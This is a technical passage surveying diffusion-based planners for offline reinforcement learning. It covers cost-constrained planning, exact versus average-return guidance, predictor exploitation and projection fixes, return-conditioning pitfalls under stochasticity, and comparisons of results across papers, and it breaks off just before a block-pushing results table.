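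SDGD's average cost stayed within the limit on 36 of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. FISOR, the safest of the seven other methods, did so on 27. A single trained SDGD model could adapt to a limit that rose from 1 to 3 to 10 during an episode. Removing the reward gradient lowered the return, and removing the condition on cost led to violations of the limit.

Chen and colleagues also reversed the roles, using cost as a gradient and reward as a condition. On the five tasks they report, this version's costs were 1.11 to 9.38 times the limit, compared with 0.03 to 0.63 times for the original. This is direct evidence that the two kinds of guidance are not interchangeable in practice, although five tasks are a small sample.

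However, separating the goals doesn't stop them from interfering. If fast driving earns more reward and also causes more collisions, the reward gradient pushes plans toward both. With exact sampling, the condition would still exclude unsafe plans, but the planner only approximates this by adding the two terms at each noise level. In Chen and colleagues' driving tests with the weakest conditioning, raising the reward strength from the lowest to the highest setting increased the reward from 0.39 to 0.51 and the cost from 0.14 to 1.84 times the limit. With the strongest conditioning, the cost rose only to 0.21 times the limit, but the reward fell from 0.41 to 0.31.

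One way to keep a planner within a cost limit is to relabel the returns used to train its reward predictor. The relabelling subtracts a large penalty from the return of any recorded stretch that incurs a cost in its first few steps, which the planner would execute before replanning. The penalty is large enough that every such stretch ranks below every stretch with a safe start. Without this relabelling, strong reward guidance broke the cost limit.

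This brings part of the safety goal into the reward predictor. The penalty doesn't depend on the limit, so the predictor penalizes early costs even when a high limit would allow them. Raising the limit changes the condition but leaves this penalty in place. Changing the reward requires training a new predictor with the old cost labels, and changing the definition of cost requires retraining both networks.

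## How reward gradients push plans away from the data

In safe planning, a strong reward gradient can push a plan past its safety limit. Even without such a limit, the gradient can push plans to where the return predictor is wrong. Part of this error would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, because training with squared error fits the predictor to the wrong function of a noisy plan. The rest comes from ordinary prediction errors on plans unlike the recorded ones. Following the gradient tends to lead to plans whose returns the predictor overestimates.

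### The exact guide at each noise level

The exponential tilt p(τ⁰) exp(αJ(τ⁰)) describes clean plans, but the sampler needs a score for noisy ones. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive it by adding noise to the tilted distribution. If q(τⁱ | τ⁰) is the density of reaching the noisy plan τⁱ from the clean plan τ⁰, the noisy version of the target is

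p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) ∝ ∫ q(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) exp(αJ(τ⁰)) dτ⁰

By Bayes' rule, q(τⁱ | τ⁰) p(τ⁰) equals pᵢ(τⁱ) p(τ⁰ | τⁱ). The factor pᵢ(τⁱ) doesn't depend on τ⁰, so it comes out of the integral:

p̃ᵢ(τⁱ) ∝ pᵢ(τⁱ) E[exp(αJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

The expectation runs over all the clean plans that the noisy one could have come from. Taking the log-gradient gives the score of the unguided model plus the gradient of

log E[exp(αJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ]

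This is the exact guide. A sampler that follows it with perfect scores and small steps draws from the tilted distribution.

Diffuser trains its return predictor with squared error, so the predictor learns the average return E[J(τ⁰) | τⁱ], and the planner multiplies the gradient of this average by α. Suppose a noisy plan will end with a return of 0 with probability 0.9 and a return of 10 with probability 0.1. With α = 1, the exact guide, log E[exp(αJ(τ⁰)) | τⁱ], is log(0.9 + 0.1e¹⁰), or about 7.7, while the average return is 1.

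The average never exceeds the exact guide, by Jensen's inequality. But a constant offset between them would not affect the plan, because guidance uses only the gradient. The table shows how fast each guide rises with q, the probability that the noisy plan ends with a return of 10.

| q | Exact guide | Its slope in q | Average return | Its slope in q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 957 | 0.01 | 10 |
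| 0.01 | 5.4 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 9 | 10 |

At q = 0.1 the slopes happen to match, even though the two values are far apart. The average return pushes far too weakly toward the good outcome when that outcome is unlikely, and too hard when it is already likely. No single α can correct both errors, because multiplying the last column by a constant leaves it flat.

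The mismatch disappears once the noise is gone, because a clean plan has only one return and both guides then equal αJ. But by then the sampler has already settled on a route, so a planner guided by the average return can miss a rare, excellent route that would be more likely under the tilted distribution.

### Does the mismatch produce impossible plans?

Lee and Choi argue that it does. They define the *guidance gap* as the distance between the gradients of the exact guide and the average return, and they state that it can be at least

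c√d / σᵢ

where d is the number of entries in the plan and c is a positive constant. On their account, the gap drives plans off the *data manifold*, the thin region of realistic trajectories within the space of all arrays of numbers, and the problem gets worse with longer plans and more complex robots.

The result shows only that some noisy trajectory has a gap of this size, not that typical ones do or that the sampler ever reaches that trajectory. The proof also treats the clean plans behind a noisy one as a plain Gaussian centred on the rescaled noisy plan, so it ignores the training data.

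The proof's last step also has a problem. It expresses the gap as the average of δε, divided by σᵢ, where ε is the noise and δ is a single number that compares how the two guides weight a clean plan. It then relies on the noise having a length of about √d, but averaging cancels most of that length. When the entries of ε are independent standard Gaussians, the average of δε can't be longer than the root-mean-square size of δ in any dimension. The gap therefore grows with √d only if the root-mean-square size of δ grows at least as fast.

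In one simple case, the mismatch cannot push plans off the data. Suppose every recorded plan obeys a linear rule, such as "next position = position + action". Noise breaks the rule, but the size of the violation depends only on the noise and gives no information about the clean plan. Neither the exact guide nor the average return depends on the violation, so neither gradient can make it worse.

In the earlier example of a robot moving along a line, guidance broke this rule, but that example applied the reward formula for clean plans directly to a partly noisy one instead of using a predictor perfectly trained on noisy plans. Walls are not linear rules, so the argument doesn't cover every kind of impossible plan. Still, it suggests that impossible plans come mainly from the predictor's errors, or from using a clean reward formula on noisy plans, rather than from the average-return target.

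### Training the exact guide by comparison

Lu, Chen and colleagues train a network f_φ to approximate the exact guide by a method they call *contrastive energy prediction*. Each training step draws K clean samples and adds noise to all of them at the same level. It gives each sample a weight based on its clean return,

wₖ = exp(αJ(τₖ⁰)) / Σⱼ exp(αJ(τⱼ⁰))

and asks the network to reproduce these weights from the noisy samples alone:

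L(φ) = E[ −Σₖ wₖ log( exp f_φ(τₖⁱ, i) / Σⱼ exp f_φ(τⱼⁱ, i) ) ]

For example, if two samples have returns of 0 and 2, their weights at α = 1 are 0.12 and 0.88. Because the weights contain the exponential, the network learns an average of exp(αJ) instead of an average of J. Adding a constant to all its outputs changes neither the loss nor the gradient used for steering.

Lu, Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the method recovers the exact gradient if the weights are not divided by their sum. In practice they do divide the weights, because a few very high returns would otherwise make training unstable. This introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows.

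Exact guidance requires retraining for each new strength α, because α is part of the training target and doubling the trained gradient doesn't give the exact guide for 2α. Diffuser's users can change α without retraining, but the guidance won't be exact at any value.

In two-dimensional tests, contrastive training matched the tilted distribution better than squared error did, especially at high strengths. Lu, Chen and colleagues also used contrastive training in a diffusion policy for offline reinforcement learning. The policy averaged 78.3 on AntMaze and 86.6 on the locomotion tasks, where the same table lists Diffuser at 75.3. These scores don't measure how much an exact guide would improve Diffuser, because the policy also learns a Q-function and doesn't generate plans.

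### Mistakes on unfamiliar plans

The return predictor is trained only on recorded plans with noise added. At low noise levels, these all lie close to the recordings, and the network extrapolates for plans farther away. Its predictions for those plans may be too low or too high. The gradient steers away from plans whose returns are underestimated, so those errors do little harm, but it steers toward plans whose returns are overestimated.

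Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, analyse an extreme case in which all the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and the reward increases only in a direction perpendicular to it. Every real sample then has the same reward, so samples can only gain reward by leaving the subspace. They prove, for one noise schedule, that adding the reward's gradient directly to the score gives samples a component outside the subspace that is at least proportional to the guidance strength.

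Guo and colleagues propose evaluating the reward on a prediction of the clean sample instead. The denoising network estimates the clean sample from the noisy one. The planner then computes the reward of that estimate and differentiates it through the network to get the gradient for the noisy sample. They prove that with a perfect denoising network, this *look-ahead* gradient lies within the data's subspace when the reward is linear. In simulations with 64-dimensional data from a 16-dimensional subspace, it left the subspace much less than a direct gradient did.

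A plan can stay in the subspace and still be impossible to carry out. If half the clean plans that could have produced a noisy plan pass to the left of a pillar and half to the right, their average runs through the pillar, and the look-ahead method would compute the reward of that average. Lu, Chen and colleagues show that this kind of guide isn't exact either, because the return of the average plan generally differs from both the average return and the exact guide.

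How much damage can unfamiliar plans do? Sun and Cheng (2026), in *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, bound it for a critic that scores single actions, and the argument is the same for plans. Suppose the critic is off by at most e_in on familiar actions and e_out on unfamiliar ones, and a fraction η of the chosen actions are unfamiliar. The average overestimate is then at most

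(1 − η) e_in + η e_out

If the critic's error is at most 1 on familiar actions and 20 on unfamiliar ones, its average error is at most 1.95 when 5% of the actions are unfamiliar and 10.5 when half of them are. Improving the critic or choosing fewer unfamiliar actions can reduce this limit.

### How the unguided model pulls back

The unguided model's score opposes such moves most strongly in directions where the recordings hardly vary. Suppose the recordings follow a Gaussian with variance v in some direction, and the predictor has a constant slope g in that direction. Completing the square, as before, shows that the tilt shifts the mean by αvg. With α = g = 1, the shift is 1 when v = 1 but only 0.0001 when v = 0.0001.

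Real recordings contain almost no mismatch between an action and the next state, so the data has a very small standard deviation in that direction. The shift there is 0.01 standard deviations. If the predictor's false slope is 1,000 times steeper, or α is 1,000 times larger, the shift becomes ten standard deviations, and the plan contains a jump that no recording has.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a procedure that repeatedly generates samples, measures the reward's gradient at their average and uses it to guide the next batch. With a concave reward and a linear denoising model, the average sample approaches the maximum of

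f(x) − (λ/2) (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄)

Here f is the reward, and x̄ and S are the mean and covariance of the data. The second term penalises distance from the mean, more heavily in low-variance directions. In their theorem, λ can't be made arbitrarily small, so guidance alone doesn't reach the unrestricted maximum. To reach it, they retrain the diffusion model on its own guided samples. This moves the samples outside the original data and also increases the errors outside the subspace.

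The pull toward known data protects a planner from a faulty predictor, but it also limits how far the planner can improve on its recordings. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026), a paper on automated bidding, describes the same opposing forces in a planner with classifier-free guidance. That planner is meant to explore beyond a narrow dataset, so the pull is an obstacle, and the random jitter helps overcome it.

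A large α can overcome the denoiser's pull toward the recordings in several ways. It moves the tilted distribution itself away from the recordings, so even an exact sampler would produce plans farther from them. A real sampler also takes only a few steps. At level 2 of Diffuser's 20 levels, where the variance is about 0.006, a gradient of 10 shifts the plan by 0.006 when α is 0.1 and by 6 when α is 100, and only one denoising step remains to correct the shift. Like the return predictor, the denoising network learned from noisy recordings, so its estimate of the way back may be no more reliable than the predicted return when a plan is far from those recordings.

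### What experiments show about stronger guidance

The most direct test would be to measure the predicted and achieved returns of the same plans as α increases. If the gradient exploits the predictor, the predicted return should keep rising after the achieved return levels off or starts to fall. The available experiments test parts of this. When Guo and colleagues applied stronger guidance to the image generator Stable Diffusion, the final reward was higher, and as the reward rose the images changed from realistic photographs to abstract ones. Their reward was a network with a randomly initialised last layer, so there was no separate measure of true quality.

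Sun and Cheng study control tasks, although they steer diffusion policies rather than planners. They measure the achieved return and the share of actions that are unusually far from those recorded in similar states. One of their samplers follows the gradient of a learned Q-function, and the other, LRT-Diffusion, steers only after enough evidence has accumulated.

LRT-Diffusion trains a network with two outputs, one to denoise all recorded actions and the other to denoise only the 20% with the highest advantage. After each denoising step, the sampler computes the log-likelihood ratio of that step under the two outputs and adds it to a running total. Sampling stays close to ordinary recorded behaviour while the total is low, then shifts smoothly toward the high-advantage output as the total passes a threshold. Sun and Cheng use simulated denoising runs to set the threshold so that only a chosen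 share of them, between 0.1% and 20%, would pass it by chance.

The table shows the achieved return, in raw reward units, and the share of unusual actions. Each sampler uses the setting that produced its highest average return.

| Dataset | Gated: return | Gated: unusual actions | Gradient: return | Gradient: unusual actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 329 | 1.8% | 363 | 6.3% |
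| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 558 | 1.1% | 598 | 13.1% |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 315 | 0.4% | 373 | 3.8% |
| Hopper medium | 744 | 9.2% | 1,176 | 9.3% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 3,526 | 3.6% | 4,404 | 5.1% |
| Walker2d medium | 568 | 10.8% | 2,282 | 5.3% |

On the medium-replay data, the gate removed at least 70% of the unusual actions and lowered the return by 7% to 16%. On the medium data, it lowered the return much more for little benefit, and on Walker2d medium it both lowered the return and increased the number of unusual actions. Adding a small gradient step to the gated sampler gave the highest average return on all six datasets, but that return was at most 7% higher than with the gradient alone, and the combination produced about as many unusual actions as the gradient did.

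The gradient produced more reward than the gate on every dataset, in most cases with more unusual actions, so moving away from the data is not always a mistake. But the comparison can't show how bad exploitation gets, because it uses only each sampler's best setting and so excludes the strengths at which the gradient would do the most harm.

Exploitation could also explain why Janner and colleagues used such a small α for Diffuser on the medium-expert Hopper data. But they don't report results for larger values, and the scale of the predicted returns could be the reason instead.

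### Projecting plans onto nearby recordings

Lee and Choi's remedy, Local Manifold Approximation and Projection (LoMAP), leaves both networks as they are and corrects the plan during sampling. After a guided step to level i − 1, it

1. estimates the clean plan from the noisy one,
2. finds the 5, 10 or 20 recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate,
3. adds noise to those recordings at level i − 1,
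4. uses principal component analysis to find the few directions that account for 99% of the variation among them, and
5. removes every part of the plan that lies outside those directions.

Lee and Choi found that the projection works best in the middle and later stages of sampling, and skipping it elsewhere also saves time. They report these average scores:

| Tasks | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
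|---|---|---|
| Diffuser on Maze2D, fixed goal | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Diffuser on Maze2D, changing goals | 129.4 | 138.9 |
| Diffuser on locomotion | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| Diffuser on AntMaze | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| Hierarchical Diffuser on AntMaze | 55.3 | 86.7 |

Hierarchical Diffuser uses one diffusion model to plan a series of subgoals and another to plan the movements between them. The large AntMaze gains are the best evidence that projection helps in difficult tasks. The locomotion gain is less certain. Lee and Choi copied Diffuser's locomotion scores from its original paper but tuned the guidance strength and the number of neighbours for their own version. One dataset, medium Hopper, also accounts for about 40% of the total gain; its score rose from 74.3 to 93.7.

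They also measured whether the locomotion plans matched the simulator's physics, by comparing each planned next state with the state the planned action would actually produce. LoMAP lowered the squared error on all nine datasets, by between 8% and 39%, which supports the idea that it makes plans more realistic. But without figures for unguided plans, we can't tell how much of the original error came from the reward gradient.

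The wall-crossing test gives a stronger reason for the same doubt. Lee and Choi generated maze plans between random starts and goals, and counted a start-goal pair as a failure if any of its plans passed through a wall. On the large maze, Diffuser failed on 50% of pairs with 10 plans per pair and 66% with 30. With LoMAP added, it failed on 35% and 38%. The planners received only a start and a goal, and the description of the test mentions no return gradient, so Diffuser can evidently plan paths through walls without reward guidance.

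The test is weak evidence for the paper's claim that inexact reward guidance is the main cause of impossible plans, because overwriting the start and goal, or ordinary errors in the denoising network, would produce the same crossings. This objection doesn't count against LoMAP as a repair.

Another demonstration in the paper adds guidance toward rare plans instead of high returns. The guidance helped Diffuser find shortcuts it would otherwise have missed, but it also produced more plans that crossed walls. LoMAP removed many of the crossings and kept the shortcuts. Lee and Choi show these results only in pictures.

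Projection keeps plans close to the recorded data, which may prevent new behaviour. The similarity measure it uses may also work poorly for very high-dimensional states such as camera images.

### Penalising plans that are hard to restore

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, use the diffusion model itself to detect bad plans. They add a large amount of noise to a finished plan, denoise it again and measure how far the result is from the original. They call the average distance the *restoration gap*. The gap should be small for a realistic plan and larger for a path through a wall, because the model is unlikely to recreate such a path.

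Computing the gap this way during sampling would be slow, so they train another network, G, to predict it from a noisy plan. The planner then follows the gradient of

J(τ) − βG(τ)

where β sets how heavily the gap counts against the return. On locomotion this raised the average from 75.3 to 81.2. In block stacking, the score rose from 53.3 to 63.3 without a required order and from 44.3 to 53.0 with one.

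The locomotion figures need the same caution as LoMAP's, and the baseline scores also differ between papers. Lee, Kim and Choi list Diffuser at 58.5 on medium Hopper, while Lee and Choi list it at 74.3. Restoration-gap guidance scored 82.5 on that dataset, so its gain is either 24 points or 8, depending on which baseline is right. The two methods' average scores, 82.8 and 81.2, differ by less than the two papers' Diffuser scores do.

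Guidance can also exploit the gap predictor. On the large Maze2D task, Lee and colleagues found that performance fell as they increased the planning budget, because guidance began to produce adversarial plans with a low predicted gap that were no better. To fix this, they use an *attribution map*, which shows how much each part of the plan contributes to the prediction. A plan that really passes through a wall usually does so over several consecutive steps, so a prediction that depends on one isolated step is suspicious. They therefore penalise maps that vary sharply along the plan. The penalty raised the score from 135.4 to 143.9, compared with 123.5 for Diffuser alone. On locomotion, where plans are much shorter, it added only 0.4 points.

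A second learned network doesn't remove the problem, because its gradient can also lead to plans on which it is wrong. *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* adds the gradient of a learned transition model to the reward gradient, which carries the same risk. A penalty from a second network helps if the two networks have different errors, since a plan that exploits an error in one is then unlikely to exploit an error in the other. LoMAP compares plans with recorded data, so it has no extra predictor to exploit, but it must search the dataset while it plans.

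### Local optima and rules without useful gradients

A planner that follows a reward's gradient can end up at the wrong goal even when the reward is perfectly accurate. The gradient gives only the small change that increases the reward most, so following it may lead to a nearby minor goal when a distant one has a much higher reward. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) studies tasks where this problem arises.

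In one maze task, a robot must pick up gold before reaching its final destination. The true score depends only on the planned state closest to the gold, so its gradient is zero for every other state. Jeon and colleagues therefore steer with a smoother substitute, the sum of the distances from every planned state to the gold. This pulls the whole plan toward the gold, including the parts that should lead to the destination. The best guidance strength depends on how far the gold lies from the shortest route, so a value that works for one gold position can fail for another.

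Their planner searches in two stages. It first generates a batch of varied *parent* plans, using a force that pushes them apart. This force acts on the parts of the state that don't affect the reward, such as a robot arm's joint angles when the reward depends only on where the blocks are. The reward gradient can steer the other parts at this stage, but leaving it off lets the planner explore more widely.

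In the second stage, the planner picks a random point in each parent, keeps everything before it and adds a little noise to the rest. It then runs a few denoising steps with the reward gradient to produce an improved *child* plan. Finally, it scores all the plans and executes the best. In the gold task it chooses by the true score, since comparing finished plans doesn't require a gradient.

Starting guidance from a realistic plan also helps keep the plan close to the data. Jeon and colleagues analyse a reward with two peaks, a narrow one on the data's subspace and a wide one off it. They prove that, under their assumptions, guidance from pure noise ends near the wide peak, the only one with a noticeable slope from far away, while guidance from a slightly noisy unguided plan reaches the narrow one.

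The table compares the full search with simpler versions. "Best of many" draws a batch of plans and keeps the one with the highest score. In the block task, the reward has a narrow peak near a broader, lower one.

| Task | Diffuser | Best of many | Full search | No child plans | No repulsion between parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, fixed destination | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 | 24.7 | 40.1 |
| Gold, changing destination | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 | 47.2 | 70.4 |
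| Block placement with two peaks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 | 35.5 | 66.6 |
| AntMaze, goals found | 1.5 | 61.3 | 66.1 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

Diffuser drew only one plan at a time in the block and AntMaze tests, while the other methods drew between 6 and 256. The fairer comparison is between the full search and the baseline that samples many plans and keeps the best. The full search still wins on every task, by a wide margin on the first three and a small one on AntMaze.

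Refining the parents accounts for most of the gain on the first three tasks. Without child plans, the scores drop almost to those of best of many, whereas removing the repulsion lowers them by at most 3.6 points. The reward gradient is thus much more useful for improving a plan that is already realistic than for shaping one from pure noise. Generating the extra plans and computing the distance between every pair for the repulsion make each decision slower.

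## Unseen return targets and lucky outcomes

Return-conditioned guidance has no separate return predictor whose errors a gradient could exploit. Ajay and colleagues argue that Decision Diffuser doesn't risk distribution shift at all, because it learns by fitting recorded data. But someone still has to choose the target return, usually the highest one. Few recordings reach such a return, and those that do may have reached it by luck. It may also be impossible to reach from the robot's current position.

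### Requests outside the training data

The training loss measures errors only for labels that occur in the dataset, so it doesn't determine what the network does with any other label. Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to travel across a floor, and its return equals that distance. If the recorded plans range from 0 to 1, a well-trained network turns a label of 0.7 into a plan of 0.7. Given a label of 1.2, one such network might continue the pattern and output 1.2, while another that fits the data equally well might level off at 1. The plan of 1.2 is better than any in the data if the floor continues beyond 1, but it leads to a collision if there is a wall at 1.

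A familiar label can also be new in combination with the current state. For example, the robot may be in a dead end of the maze from which no recorded run earned more than 0.3. The label 1 occurs elsewhere in the data, but never with this starting point. The network might rely mainly on the state and plan an ordinary drive out of the dead end, or rely mainly on the label and produce a plan that jumps to states typical of high-return runs, which the robot can't reach in time.

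Guidance magnifies such errors. The combined noise prediction includes the labelled prediction multiplied by ω, so an error of δ in the labelled prediction becomes ωδ. At Decision Diffuser's strongest setting, ω = 1.8, the error nearly doubles.

In the gait experiment, giving the network the sum of two gait labels produced no gait at all. Each label has a 1 for one gait and 0 for the others, so the sum might be (1, 1, 0). Ajay and colleagues attribute the failure to the network never having seen such a label in training. The experiment shows that a new mixture of familiar labels can produce behavior unlike what any of them produces alone. It doesn't predict what a slightly excessive target return would do, because a target of 1.1 is close to 1, whereas the summed label is far from either gait's own label.

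Lu and colleagues found that always requesting a target return of 1 could give unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tuned the target for each task between 0.5 and 1.5, along with guidance strengths from 1 to 6. When they reimplemented Decision Diffuser for the Adroit hand tasks, they searched 35 combinations of target and strength on each task, with targets from 0.4 to 1.2. A target below 1 can work better than 1 if the network has seen many more recordings with returns near that target. But users can't tell from the training loss which target is best, so they have to tune it through trials too.

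### One target for a whole episode

The return that a robot can still earn usually falls during an episode. Suppose it can collect four coins, each worth 1, and the label is the reward from the current step to the end, divided by 4. At the start, a target of 1 means collecting all four coins. After the robot has collected three, the highest label it can still achieve is 0.25, but a fixed target of 1 would require four more coins. This matters less for a running robot, because for most of the episode it can earn about as much over the next few hundred steps as it could at the start.

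Lu and colleagues suggest this may be one reason return conditioning did no better than reward gradients in their planner, although image researchers generally prefer the classifier-free method. They say there is no trivial way to adjust the target return.

Some return-conditioned policies, such as Decision Transformer, subtract each reward from the target as the robot receives it. In the coin example, the target falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. With discounting, the new target is (old target − reward)/γ. This rule works only if the first target was achievable and nothing goes wrong later. If the robot knocks a coin into a pit, it receives no reward, so the target stays the same even though the robot can no longer reach it.

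### How the error grows with the target

Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, analyse what happens as the target reward rises beyond the rewards in the data. Only a small part of their dataset has reward labels. They fit a reward model to that part, use it to label the rest and train a diffusion model conditioned on the labels. The data have D dimensions but lie in a d-dimensional subspace, with d smaller than D. The reward is linear within the subspace, and leaving the subspace lowers it.

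For a target a, they measure the shortfall, which is a minus the average reward of the generated samples. They bound it by the sum of three errors:

- errors in the reward model,
- errors of the diffusion model within the subspace, and
- the reward lost by leaving the subspace.

When the covariance of the data within the subspace is known, the second error is at most proportional to

a · max(a, d) · ((d²D + D²d)/n)^(1/6)

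where n is the number of unlabelled samples. Doubling the target doubles this term while a is below d, and quadruples it once a is above d. Yuan and colleagues interpret the change as the point where the data stop covering the requested samples. More data help slowly. Because of the sixth root, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples, and offsetting a fourfold increase takes 4,096 times as many.

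The threshold at d is a poor guide to the highest reward found in real data. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward has a standard deviation of at most 1. When d = 16, the bound therefore changes shape only at a target at least 16 standard deviations above the average, far above any reward a dataset is likely to contain.

The simulation uses data that lie in a 16-dimensional subspace of a 64-dimensional space. For low targets, the average reward of the samples rose almost in step with the target. At higher targets, the average reward levelled off and then fell, while the samples moved away from the subspace and their rewards became more spread out. This happened with plain conditioning (ω = 1), so amplification wasn't the cause.

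Yuan and colleagues also ran an image experiment, which puts a target return and a reward gradient in the same method. A network predicts the reward m of a noisy image, and guidance adds

k (y − m) ∇m

to the score, where y is the target and k the strength. The push stops once the predicted reward reaches the target. If the target is too high to reach, the push never stops, and the method behaves like a reward gradient with a large α. At every strength they tried, a higher target raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between the predicted and the true reward. This is the pattern expected when guidance exploits a predictor, and a reachable target limits it by giving the push somewhere to stop.

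Decision Diffuser labels its recordings with their actual returns, so it has no reward-model error. The later *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) also analyzes guidance without a reward model, and its bound still depends on a coefficient for the shift between the recorded data and the requested samples. Ajay and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong, because fitting recorded data protects a planner when requests are typical, but the choice of target can itself create a distribution shift.

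Penalising plans that stray from the recorded data can limit the damage. In *Conditional Diffusion Model with OOD Mitigation as High-Dimensional Offline Resource Allocation Planner*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a return-conditioned planner to assign time slots and channels in a radio network. One version penalises plans according to a smoothed distance from the recorded states. They prove that this distance bounds the model's true uncertainty if that uncertainty changes smoothly from state to state. The penalty's weight must also be set, and it controls how much return the planner may give up to stay near the data.

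### When good returns are too rare

An achievable target return can still be useless because almost no recording reached it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which only the recorded agent's choices are random. The agent can take either of two routes from the start. On the good route, each right action earns 1, but the recorded agent chose the right action only 10% of the time. On the poor route, each right action earns 0.5, and the agent chose the right action half the time. After a wrong action on either route, the agent earns nothing more.

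A return of 3 requires three right actions on the good route, which has a probability of about 0.001, or six on the poor route, which has a probability of about 0.016. Most recorded episodes with a return of 3 therefore follow the poor route, and a policy conditioned on a return of 3 will do the same. Conditioning favours the good route only if the target return exceeds the poor route's maximum, which is half the number of steps. For an episode of 20 steps, the chance of recording such a return is at most one in ten billion. Dynamic programming needs only examples of the good route's individual steps.

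Neural networks failed in a similar way when Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained them to steer a point around a plane toward a goal in the centre. The training data were random walks that drifted toward the top right. In one version, each step in a ring around the goal gave a reward of -1. Walks that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained inside it, so hardly any had a positive return. The two return-conditioned policies, RvS and Decision Transformer, never learned to get a positive return. When the reward rose gradually toward the goal, both did well, though not as well as the value-based method IQL.

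### Paying for luck

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a return of 1. Action B gives a return of 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its average return is 0.2. The robot chose each action in half of the recordings. It chose B in every recording with a return of 2, so a planner conditioned on a return of 2 always chooses B and gets an average return of 0.2.

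An exponential tilt over whole trajectories has the same problem. The three possible trajectories are A, B with a win, and B with a loss, with frequencies 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. At α = 1, multiplying these frequencies by exp(αR) gives weights of 1.36, 0.37 and 0.45, so the planner chooses B with probability 0.38. The table compares the return in the sampled plans with the average return the robot would get.

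| Steering | Probability of B | Return in the plans | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tilt, α = 1 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Tilt, α = 3 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.46 |
| Conditioned on 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditioned on 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Both methods treat winning as part of the plan, as though the robot could choose to win. A weak tilt helps because it mainly removes the losing trajectories, but a strong tilt favours the rare winning trajectories. No value of α brings the probability of B below 37.5%.

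Whether Diffuser makes this mistake depends on whether the planned states show the lucky outcome. If they do, the return predictor correctly gives that plan a return of 2, and the gradient favours it. Luck that affects only the reward, or that comes after the end of the plan, does not show in the planned states and actions, so a predictor trained with squared error gives B its average return of 0.2. With that predictor, an exact tilt would choose B with probability 0.31 at α = 1 and 0.08 at α = 3, so stronger guidance would help. Raw return labels are not averaged in this way. B was chosen in every recording labelled 2, whether or not the plan shows why the return was high.

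Requesting a return of 1 solves this example, but a user would have to know that 1 is the right target. Setting the target to the highest return recorded from the current state can help with unreachable targets, but here it would make the target 2.

Even a modest target can fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes three actions that are equally common in the recordings. One always returns 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles averages −2.5 but returns 1 often enough to make up a third of the recordings with that return. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses this gamble a third of the time and averages (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although the safe action guarantees 1. More data would not help, because the policy learns about the gamble only from recordings in which it returned 1.

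Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no return target produces the best behavior. For example, suppose the recorded agent chose a good action 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The good action yields a return of 1 with probability 0.9, the bad one with probability 0.1, and both yield 0 otherwise. The two actions then account for equal shares of the recordings with a return of 1. A planner asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and gets an average return of 0.5, and one asked for 0 does worse. Always choosing the good action would give an average return of 0.9.

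Amplifying the label can help in this last case. If the planner sampled exactly from the powered distribution at ω = 2, it would choose the good action 90% of the time and get an average return of 0.82. Amplification can't help in the first example, where A never yields a return of 2.

### Conditions for near-optimal behaviour

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning comes close to its target when three conditions hold:

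1. **Coverage:** from every starting state, at least a fraction c of the recordings earn exactly the target return.
2. **Near determinism:** after any action, the reward and next state differ from their usual values with probability at most q.
3. **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

With T steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the target is then at most

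q (1/c + 2) T²

For example, with 10 steps, q = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only 1% of recordings reach the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. High targets are usually rare, so even a little randomness can matter. When nothing is random (q = 0), a policy conditioned on the best achievable return is optimal as long as some fraction of the recordings reached it.

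Decision Diffuser's fixed target breaks the third condition whenever the robot receives a reward. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the correct policy. A second theorem covers limited data. Its error bound is also inversely proportional to coverage. The part of the bound due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving that part takes 16 times as many recordings.

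Both theorems concern policies that predict actions directly. A diffusion planner might generalise differently, but the luck example doesn't depend on the network, since it uses exact probabilities.

Paster and colleagues point out that most offline benchmark tasks, including D4RL's locomotion tasks, are deterministic or nearly so. In such tasks, repeating an action sequence that once earned a high return will probably earn it again, so a good score is little evidence that a planner can distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes.

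### The block-pushing test

Ajay and colleagues also ran the torque-controlled version of their block-pushing task with randomness added. At each step, a random action replaces the planner's choice with probability p. Each value of p has its own dataset of a million transitions. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over five training runs.

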